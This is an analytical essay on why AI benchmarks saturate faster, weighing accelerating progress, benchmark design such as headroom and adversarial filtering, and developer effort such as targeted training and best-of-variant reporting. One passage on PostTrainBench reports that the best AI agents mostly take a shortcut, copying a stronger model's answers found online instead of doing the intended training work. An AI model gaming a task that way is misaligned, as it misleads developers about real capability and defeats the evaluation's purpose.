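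Burnham suggests checking whether scores on an unusual test, one that developers are unlikely to have trained for, follow general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues ran a similar check with three tests that psychologists use on people: completing patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. This favours the view that general capability extends to tasks developers didn't train for, though the tests are well known and the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

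The result was very different for the pattern puzzles in image form, where the correlation with the general average was only 0.09. With ten models at most, the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7, so this is weak evidence of a separate ability. If many such abilities exist, a benchmark's lifetime depends on which of them developers choose to train, even though the same model takes every test.

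## The view that AI progress has sped up

If AI progress is accelerating, benchmark lifetimes could keep falling, whereas a switch from separate systems to general models would shorten them only once. Kiela and colleagues took the view that progress has sped up in their 2023 Contextual AI post, which contrasts how long tests last now with how long they lasted "before the AI revolution". Stanford HAI wrote in 2026 that evaluations are being "outpaced by the progress they were built to measure".

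### Harder tests

The best argument for this view is that benchmark makers have made tests harder, but the tests have not lasted longer. Contextual AI cites SuperGLUE, which was meant to outlast GLUE, and the much harder tests that followed it.

Models have reached the human baseline on some recent tests faster than they did on GLUE, despite starting further below it. At a constant pace of progress, the larger gaps should have taken longer to close. GLUE's starting score was 17 points below its human baseline, and models closed that gap in 14 months. They closed a gap of 31 points on GPQA Diamond in ten months and a gap of 57 points on ARC-AGI-2 in 11 months.

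MMLU and HLE are exceptions. MMLU, with a gap of 46 points, took 39 months to saturate, and HLE still had room for improvement after 22. A very low starting score also doesn't show how far a test is beyond current models. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o solved 6% of the problems in OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a school mathematics contest. OpenAI's o1, released seven months later, solved 73%.

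### Why a steady pace is not enough

If AI progress is steady, benchmarks last equally long as long as each is equally far beyond the best models at its release. Suppose the best models gain 10 points of capability a year, and saturating each new benchmark takes a model 20 points better than the best one at its release. Every benchmark then lasts two years, even though each is harder than the last.

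Benchmark lifetimes would halve if the pace of AI progress doubled, but also if the pace stayed the same and benchmark makers set tests half as far ahead of the best models. A test from 2025 can be far harder than one from 2018 without being any farther ahead of the best models of its time. So the argument that progress has sped up because harder tests now saturate sooner needs support from a measure of pace that does not depend on how long any one test lasted.

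### The pace on Epoch AI's index

The ECI is the most direct measure of this kind. Epoch AI fits a single formula to scores on dozens of benchmarks:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

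Results from models tested on both an easier and a harder benchmark link the two. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K but 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, and o3-mini scored 77% on OTIS Mock AIME but 11% on FrontierMath. These links put grade-school arithmetic and very hard mathematics on the same scale, although no single test can measure the whole range. The scale's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

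Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. The faster trend is a line through 13 models that set a record when they came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The slower one uses ten non-reasoning models that set records in their own group, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The two periods overlap by more than five months, so this compares two kinds of model rather than two separate periods.

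The slower rate also depends heavily on one year with almost no improvement. Claude 3 Opus, the first model to beat GPT-4, came almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points higher. In the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, not far below the later rate for reasoning models. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 121 to 130. If its true score is near the bottom of that range, non-reasoning models improved faster than 6 points a year.

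An earlier estimate used data going back to December 2021. It put the pace at about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though Epoch AI warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. The April 2024 change again suggests that the speed-up began before the first reasoning models, which came five months later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted the following months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The result also held when Epoch AI corrected for more frequent releases, which can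 make progress look faster than it is. Several steadily accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

### An index made of benchmark scores

The ECI is calculated from benchmark scores, so using it to explain why benchmarks saturate sooner may be circular. If developers train models on tasks like those in the benchmarks, scores will rise faster, and so will the index.

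The ECI avoids one kind of circularity because its formula uses neither release dates nor saturation dates. The formula also gives easy tests a low difficulty, so a series of easy new benchmarks could saturate quickly without making the index rise faster. But it cannot separate a gain in general ability from the effect of training aimed at the tests.

Epoch AI accepts much of this second point. It notes that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have explicitly targeted. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so the fields suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI says progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

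Epoch AI also found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits, which would fit the idea that targeted training caused the speed-up elsewhere. However, the results cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

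### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, as timed on human experts, that it should complete successfully half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. GPT-5's horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. This number describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model usually finishes them much sooner.

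The latest estimate, which METR (2026) published in January, is that horizons have doubled about every 197 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023. That would make recent progress about one and a half times as fast as the long-run trend. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211, which includes the long-run figure. The evidence for a speed-up therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks.

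The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in these times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time still changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the growth rate.

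METR's tasks have also begun to saturate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few tasks long enough to be difficult for such a model, and METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

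Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend exaggerates what models can do in real work. In his comparison, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This objection is weaker when the trend is used to explain benchmark lifetimes, because benchmarks also consist mostly of tidy tasks with clear answers. But it suggests that scores can improve faster than usefulness at work, so faster saturation is not good evidence of faster progress in general.

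### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so it does not depend on benchmark questions. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Developers also call it log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In METR's analysis of these data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

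The sudden change may partly reflect OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep fall could end once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and it would be little evidence of progress at other developers.

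Loss also misses some of the gains that saturate benchmarks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

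### When progress sped up

The measures disagree about when the pace changed and by how much:

| Measure | Later pace compared with earlier pace | Date of change |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, by kind of model | 2.3 times as fast | September 2024, with the first reasoning models |
| ECI, earlier estimate | 1.9 times | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon, as analysed by Epoch AI | 1.4 times | October 2024 |
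| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 times | February 2026 |

When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, neither the ECI nor an index from METR showed a similar change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis to explain the mismatch, which is that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer. Loss does not measure this gain.

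There is also disagreement about whether progress sped up again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it from the published version. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes that METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research.

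The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), proposes a simpler reading, that Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from the same large-scale training in reasoning. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, but the industry's frontier need not have sped up twice.

Epoch AI's list of record-setting models doesn't settle whether progress has sped up. The top score rose at about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then at about 18 a year until Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. But no model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5's score by 1 September, and extending the second period to that date lowers its rate to between 13 and 14 points a year.

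A speed-up in 2024 fits the short lifetimes of ARC-AGI-2 and GPQA Diamond. The first model to beat experts on GPQA Diamond was a reasoning model. But a 2024 speed-up is too late to explain the largest drop in benchmark lifetimes, between tests from before 2016 and those that followed, because models had already passed people on SQuAD and GLUE by mid-2019. METR's series begins in 2019 and the ECI's standard data in 2023, so neither can show whether an earlier acceleration caused that drop.

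## The view that benchmark design is the cause

Even if AI improves at a steady pace, benchmarks will saturate sooner when their makers set the difficulty closer to what the best models can already do. On this view, many newer tests consist of short, text-only questions that a program can check, most of them just slightly too hard for current models, so one new generation of models can saturate the whole test.

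How quickly a benchmark saturates depends on the range of its questions' difficulty as well as the level. Suppose a model solves every question up to its own level of ability, the best model is at level 10, and each generation gains two levels. If a test's questions lie between levels 10 and 12, the best score goes from 0% to 100% in one generation. If they are spread evenly between levels 10 and 30, the same rise takes ten generations. The best model starts at 0% on both tests, so the starting scores don't show which test will saturate sooner.

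### Short, text-only and easy to grade

In a May 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Greg Burnham wrote that most reasoning benchmarks use text-only tasks that human experts can do in several hours and that have easy-to-grade answers. He called this recipe obsolete because models have saturated many of the science, mathematics and programming tests that follow it.

Benchmark makers have good reasons to keep tests simple. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, argues that people don't use tests that are complicated or take a lot of work to run. He can't think of a great test without a single-number score. BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, was informative but never caught on, partly because it was laborious to run. Wei also says people stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE because models saturated them too quickly. Simplicity helps a test become popular, but it may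 also let models saturate the test sooner.

Simple formats can also contain shortcuts that let a model score higher without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. In multiple-choice tests, for example, the right answer sometimes stands out from the invented wrong ones. The blogger shash42 reports in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a system can answer at least half of MMMU-Pro, a test about images, without seeing them. GPQA was checked for such shortcuts and the affected questions were removed, which may have helped it last.

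But MNIST and ImageNet also had short tasks and easy grading, and they lasted for years. An answer is a single digit in MNIST and a label in ImageNet, and a program can count the errors on both. A simple format therefore can't be enough by itself to shorten a benchmark's lifetime. Recent tests are more often text-only, which matters mainly because general language models can attempt any test made of text.

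The data on answer formats don't support the design view either. Of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues sampled, 28 had a fixed set of possible answers and 31 asked for free responses. The two groups were similar in age, and the researchers found no meaningful difference in saturation. However, free responses can be easy to grade, for instance when the answer is a number or a computer program. The sample also excluded tests with images, so it can't show whether text-only tests have shorter lifetimes.

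### Headroom as a design choice

Many benchmark makers now aim for a lot of headroom, which is the distance between the starting score and the ceiling. *AutoBencher* (2024) presents a system that uses a language model to search for new test datasets. One of its three criteria is that a dataset be hard enough to leave headroom for existing models.

Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares a good benchmark to a unit test that programmers write before their code works, so that it fails at first and shows them what to fix. His example is SWE-bench, the larger set of software problems from which OpenAI later drew SWE-bench Verified. In May 2024 the best system solved 12.5% of the problems and the second best 3.8%. Konwinski wants such benchmarks to attract research effort, although that effort will also saturate them sooner.

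Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, gives more specific advice in an essay on building good benchmarks. El Filali and Bedar (2026) summarise it in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, writing that a benchmark on which the best model starts at 80% is "already dead" and recommending a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. Press even suggests aiming for "−200%", an impossible score meant to convey that models should have to improve a great deal before they get their first question right. He also wants benchmarks to use tasks that people really do, such as fixing reported software bugs, so that a system that solves them would be useful.

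Early benchmarks would have failed Press's test. The best systems started at over 99% accuracy on MNIST and about 72% on ImageNet, yet both benchmarks lasted for years. Many recent benchmarks had far more headroom at release, so a lack of headroom can't explain why newer benchmarks saturate sooner. Aiming for a low starting score is still useful when models improve quickly.

Too much headroom also has a cost. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express how well a question separates the best models as

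d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of frontier models, and z runs from 0 to 1 as the question leaks into training data or developers optimise for it. The function φ has a single peak at zero, so a question is most informative when its difficulty matches the frontier. If a question is far too hard, every model fails it, so it can't be used to rank them. A benchmark at "−200%" would be useless for measuring progress when it was released. A benchmark needs questions at many levels of difficulty to be useful both immediately and for a long time.

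Esposito and Zhang also argue that headroom is becoming more expensive, because few people can write questions at the limit of expert knowledge. In their model, they assume that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, though they also present data from a hiring platform showing that such experts are paid more.

### Adversarial filtering

Benchmark makers can get a low starting score without writing harder questions by throwing out whatever is easy for current models, a method called adversarial filtering. A well-known early example is SWAG, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues published in August 2018. Each of its 113,000 multiple-choice questions describes a scene and asks what happens next. The right ending comes from a real video caption, and a language model wrote the three wrong ones. Zellers and colleagues trained classifiers to spot the machine-written endings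 and repeatedly replaced the easily spotted ones with endings that were harder to detect.

The best system in the SWAG paper scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for people. Two months later BERT scored 86.3%. The BERT paper also listed 78.0% for OpenAI's first GPT, which had come out before SWAG. Much of the apparent gap between machines and people had therefore already closed when SWAG was released, because neither the filter nor the first tests had included this kind of model.

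In 2019 Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on only the four endings, without the description of the scene. It still chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. The researchers then built HellaSwag with a better text generator and with BERT in the filter, which brought BERT's score below 50%. By 2023 the best models were close to the human baseline on HellaSwag too.

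HLE, a more recent example, filtered whole questions rather than wrong answers. It tested each question on several frontier models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before experts reviewed it. An exact-answer question went to review only if every model failed it, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

Removing the questions a model answers correctly can make a test look much harder than it is. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It tries each once, and the test makers keep the roughly 700 that it fails, so its score on those is 0%. But these questions are no harder than the rest, so on a second attempt the same model will get about 210 of them right, or 30%. Anyone who compared the two scores would see rapid progress, even though the model had not changed.

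The size of this effect depends on how much the questions really differ in difficulty. In each row below, the model would average 30% on the original 1,000 questions:

| The model's chance on each question | Left after one failed attempt | Score on the next attempt | Left after four failed attempts | Score on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on all 1,000 | 700 | 30% | 240 | 30% |
| 60% on 500, 0% on 500 | 700 | 17% | 513 | 1.5% |
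| 100% on 300, 0% on 700 | 700 | 0% | 700 | 0% |

Even a strict filter removes questions at random if they are all equally hard, but if their difficulty varies, repeated attempts find the ones the model can't answer. shash42 gives a similar example and concedes that real questions vary in difficulty, but he worries that even some randomness will make scores on a filtered benchmark rise faster than the ability they measure.

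For HLE, this effect was probably small. Humanity's Last Exam reports that o1 scored 8% when tested again on the finished exam, so the published starting score already included any luck on a second attempt. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't used to filter the questions, did about as badly. The paper also cautions that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, but luck on a second attempt can't explain a rise from 8% to more than 70%.

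Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question stays in the test. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong key and the model has a 30% chance of answering each of the others correctly. After one round of filtering, about 7% of the remaining questions are faulty. After four rounds, about 18% are. The highest score a model can get by answering correctly falls with each round, so a heavily filtered test can have much less room for improvement than its starting score suggests.

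### Low starting scores that rose quickly

Starting scores on HLE (8%), FrontierMath (under 2%) and ARC-AGI-3 (under 1%) all met Press's target of 10% or less. The best score on HLE with tools passed 70% within 22 months. In 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a revised version of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, and described it as saturated.

EconoTimes (2026) reports that by October the same model had also scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. Even the lower score is a gain of more than 60 points in seven months.

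Of these three tests, HLE had the highest starting score and has lasted longest, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 started lowest and rose fastest. A score near zero shows that current models fail but not how far they are from succeeding, so Press's target is not a reliable way to get a long lifetime. Defenders of the design view can still point out that most questions on HLE and FrontierMath kept the old format of a written problem with a short, checkable answer. This defence doesn't work for ARC-AGI-3, which replaced written questions with environments that a system has to explore.

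### Whether expert-written tests last longer

GPQA's long lifetime suggests that benchmarks carefully written by experts last longer. Akhtar and colleagues looked for this effect in 60 benchmarks. Crowdsourced tests had higher rates of saturation than expert-written ones, but they were also significantly older on average (p = 0.0017), so they had had more time to saturate.

The researchers report that expert-written tests were less saturated than other tests of comparable age. They present this as a finding in the abstract, but in the body they write only that expert design "may improve" resistance to saturation. Their combined statistical model included how each test was written, yet they single out only age and test size as having consistent effects.

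The two examples they give of tests that survived long exposure are also weak. General models barely improved on the first version of ARC-AGI for years, but they came close to the ceiling in 2025. The other example is BIG-Bench Hard, whose makers chose tasks on which earlier models had done badly. It may have lasted as much because of that selection as because experts wrote the tasks.

Age also complicates the comparison between tests with documented faults and those without. The 40 benchmarks with known problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9. Faults may help models reach high scores without the intended skill, or people may have had more time to find faults in older tests. A better study would follow expert-written and crowdsourced tests from release to saturation, using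 tests with similar starting scores.

### Burnham's recipe for longer-lasting tests

In the Epoch AI newsletter, Burnham advises benchmark makers to give up at least one of four things: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks that human experts do better than AI. He accepts that this will take more time and money.

Tests with images are the easiest option to build. At a team event, Epoch AI staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and gave models the instruction manual. The models had to identify the step in which each part first appears. The best ones scored around 40%, while people seem able to do the task in well under half an hour. Burnham thinks one person can build an interesting test of this kind in a week. But he says ARC-AGI arguably belongs to this group too, and the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that adding images may not delay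 saturation much.

Longer tasks could include big software projects or a long series of card games in which a player has to improve from one game to the next. Giving a model more text to process may not be enough. On GraphWalks, which takes this older approach, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored under 40%.

For work that is hard to grade, Burnham suggests using existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Similarly, an AI system could submit an article to a law review or a story to a writing contest. Such tests lack the simple score that Wei considers essential, so fewer researchers may use them.

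A benchmark can also pose problems that nobody has yet solved, as FrontierMath: Open Problems does, and a program can still check the solutions. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems, so such problems are not necessarily beyond current models. Other tests ask a system to optimize something, such as a program's speed. These tests may have no maximum score, but they can still stop separating the best systems if those systems' scores bunch together.

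One of Burnham's examples of a test with no upper limit is PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. shash42 objects that the best agents mostly take a shortcut, finding a stronger model's worked answers online and training the small model to copy them. The score then depends largely on choosing a good model to copy, which wouldn't help a developer whose own model is already the strongest.

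Building harder tests also takes time, and models may improve before they are finished. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham suggests first releasing a small sample from the harder end of the planned test. If models solve it, the makers can change their plans early. He adds that even a test saturated on release is useful, because it shows precisely what models can do.

### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test that Epoch AI developed with METR, is an example of a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty. Adamczewski told Epoch AI that he wanted a kind of task that could be made much harder without changing the setup. The program to be rebuilt can be a ten-line tool or, in principle, an operating-system kernel with tens of millions of lines. The largest programs he described during development had about 100,000 lines.

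The finished benchmark has 25 programs, and Epoch AI checks each rebuilt version with hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of the tests are hidden from the model, so it can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test.

In April 2026, before the benchmark came out, *MirrorCode*, by METR's Rein (2026), presented preliminary results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. Someone at METR, replying to the blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, wrote that the suite seemed "partially saturated while it was being developed" and that money alone doesn't solve the problem of making long tasks.

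Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the launch in June. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. That starting score is far above Press's target, but the unsolved tasks left the benchmark room to measure progress.

One example on Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the task still counts as unsolved because a solution must pass every test. Such a strict rule can make a benchmark look less saturated than it is.

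Epoch AI describes MirrorCode as "not fully solved". Because the benchmark's programs vary widely in size, Epoch AI could drop the small, easy ones from the current leaderboard and keep the 15 medium and large ones. Each attempt can now take up to seven days and use up to ten billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), which for most programs is ten times the launch allowance. Both changes mean that scores on the leaderboard are not comparable with those in the launch paper.

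Contamination may explain some of the early success, since the original programs are open-source and models have probably seen their code in training. But models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have helped but was not the main cause.

Adamczewski's explanation is that the tasks are very precisely specified. A model can compare its program's output with the original's as often as needed, so it can measure its progress and keep correcting mistakes for days. MirrorCode's tasks are long but still easy to grade. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. These two examples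 suggest, but don't prove, that easy grading shortens a benchmark's lifetime more than short tasks do. Automatic checks help models during a task and help developers train them on similar tasks beforehand.

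## The view that research effort and targeted training are the cause

A developer that wants better results on programming tests can buy practice tasks that resemble them and reward a model for each one it solves. If this kind of effort is the main reason scores rise, benchmarks saturate sooner today because companies and researchers devote more people, money and training to them. Early speech evaluations had a handful of entrants, whereas developers tested nearly every major language model on MMLU.

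Effort can raise scores in four ways. More teams can try more methods. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Targeted training uses tasks like those in a benchmark, but not its test questions. Contamination occurs when the test questions or answers enter the training data, sometimes by accident.

### More teams and more attempts

The European Commission's article *AI research* (2021) points out that researchers' careers and project funding may depend on doing well on popular benchmarks. It summarises a study by Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, which covers 25 benchmarks and about 2,000 results. The team traced each result to its paper and grouped the people and institutions behind the papers into communities. Communities were more likely to improve the best score if they spanned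 several institutions, mixed universities with companies, and kept working on the same benchmark. According to the European Commission, including a company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook also made success more likely.

These findings show who sets records, but not whether records come sooner when more people try. Large companies had more computing power as well as more staff. All 25 benchmarks were popular, so the study can't compare them with neglected ones.

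Extra attempts also have diminishing returns. If teams work independently and their scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Real teams learn from each other, so adding teams should help more than it does in this example, but the thousands of teams in the Netflix Prize still needed years to reach its target.

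The number of benchmarks has grown too, so each could be getting no more attention than before. But attention is very uneven. Ott and colleagues found that, among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of dataset use between 2015 and 2020, found that research was concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. This might explain shorter lifetimes, but Ott and colleagues note that language processing was an exception to the trend. Researchers in that field introduced and used new datasets more than average, yet SQuAD and GLUE, two of the best-known cases of rapid saturation, are language benchmarks.

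### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and sets the probability that model A beats model B at

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

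*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that the Arena let a few companies test unreleased models privately and keep unwanted scores off the leaderboard. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private models from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

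The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much a developer could gain. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, so a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from luck.

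The paper's estimates for larger numbers of variants conflict. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 from testing 20. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would add less than either figure. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about two standard errors, or 21 points, too high. Any further gain would have to come from real differences between variants, and the highest-scoring variant may be one that users actually prefer.

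The Arena has no maximum score, so it doesn't saturate as a fixed test does. On a fixed test, picking the best variant could make a model appear to pass the human baseline early, but probably not by much. If a model averages 70% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of at most 3.3 points. The best of 27 runs would then be at most about 6.5 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose by 38 points in its first ten months, so at the same pace a lucky run would make the baseline appear to be passed less than two months early. The effect could be larger on small tests, since the same calculation gives up to 17 points for the 30 questions of one year's AIME.

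### Targeted training

Developers can now buy targeted training as reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Barber and Denain describe them in an Epoch AI newsletter as central to how frontier laboratories train models. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that AI developers pay start-ups to build environments that imitate programs such as Salesforce and Excel, so that models can learn to use them. One of these start-ups, Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million. This practice should help models on computer-use tests such as OSWorld, but that alone doesn't show how much of the rise in scores it caused.

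Reported spending on environments varies widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 story in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by a venture capital firm, puts Anthropic's actual spending in the tens of millions of dollars a year and expects laboratories' total spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic's spending grew fivefold, it would be less than $500 million.

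The best evidence that targeted training affects scores comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 openly available pretrained models, some from before November 2023 and some from after. Around that time, developers had begun adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pretraining data, or choosing the data by its effect on benchmark scores. To separate this from the effect of larger training runs, the researchers fitted the formula

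A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point where scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, they gave this training only to copies of the older models. It raised their scores by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the original lead.

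Memorised test questions could have produced the same lead, so the researchers also changed the question format. In the multiple-choice format, a model sees all the answers and picks a letter. In the cloze format, it sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. ARC in this table is a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI:

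| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze format | Newer models' lead, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Not significant | 7 points |
| ARC | Not significant | 12 points |
| HellaSwag | Not significant | 11 points |

If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have had an advantage in both formats. They were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not clearly contain more knowledge.

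The study doesn't explain why MMLU saturated. The largest of its 56 models had 70 billion parameters, and none was a closed frontier model. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, before the dividing date. A lead of 7 points is also small compared with the 46-point gap between GPT-3 and the human baseline. On GSM8K, targeted training could account for a much larger part of the rise.

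Singh and colleagues found a similarly narrow gain in an experiment with Arena data. They trained a small Cohere model on three data mixtures and compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
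| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Part of this gain may come from repeated prompts, since 7.3% of the Arena's prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. The model may also have learned to write answers that Arena users like, a skill that MMLU does not measure.

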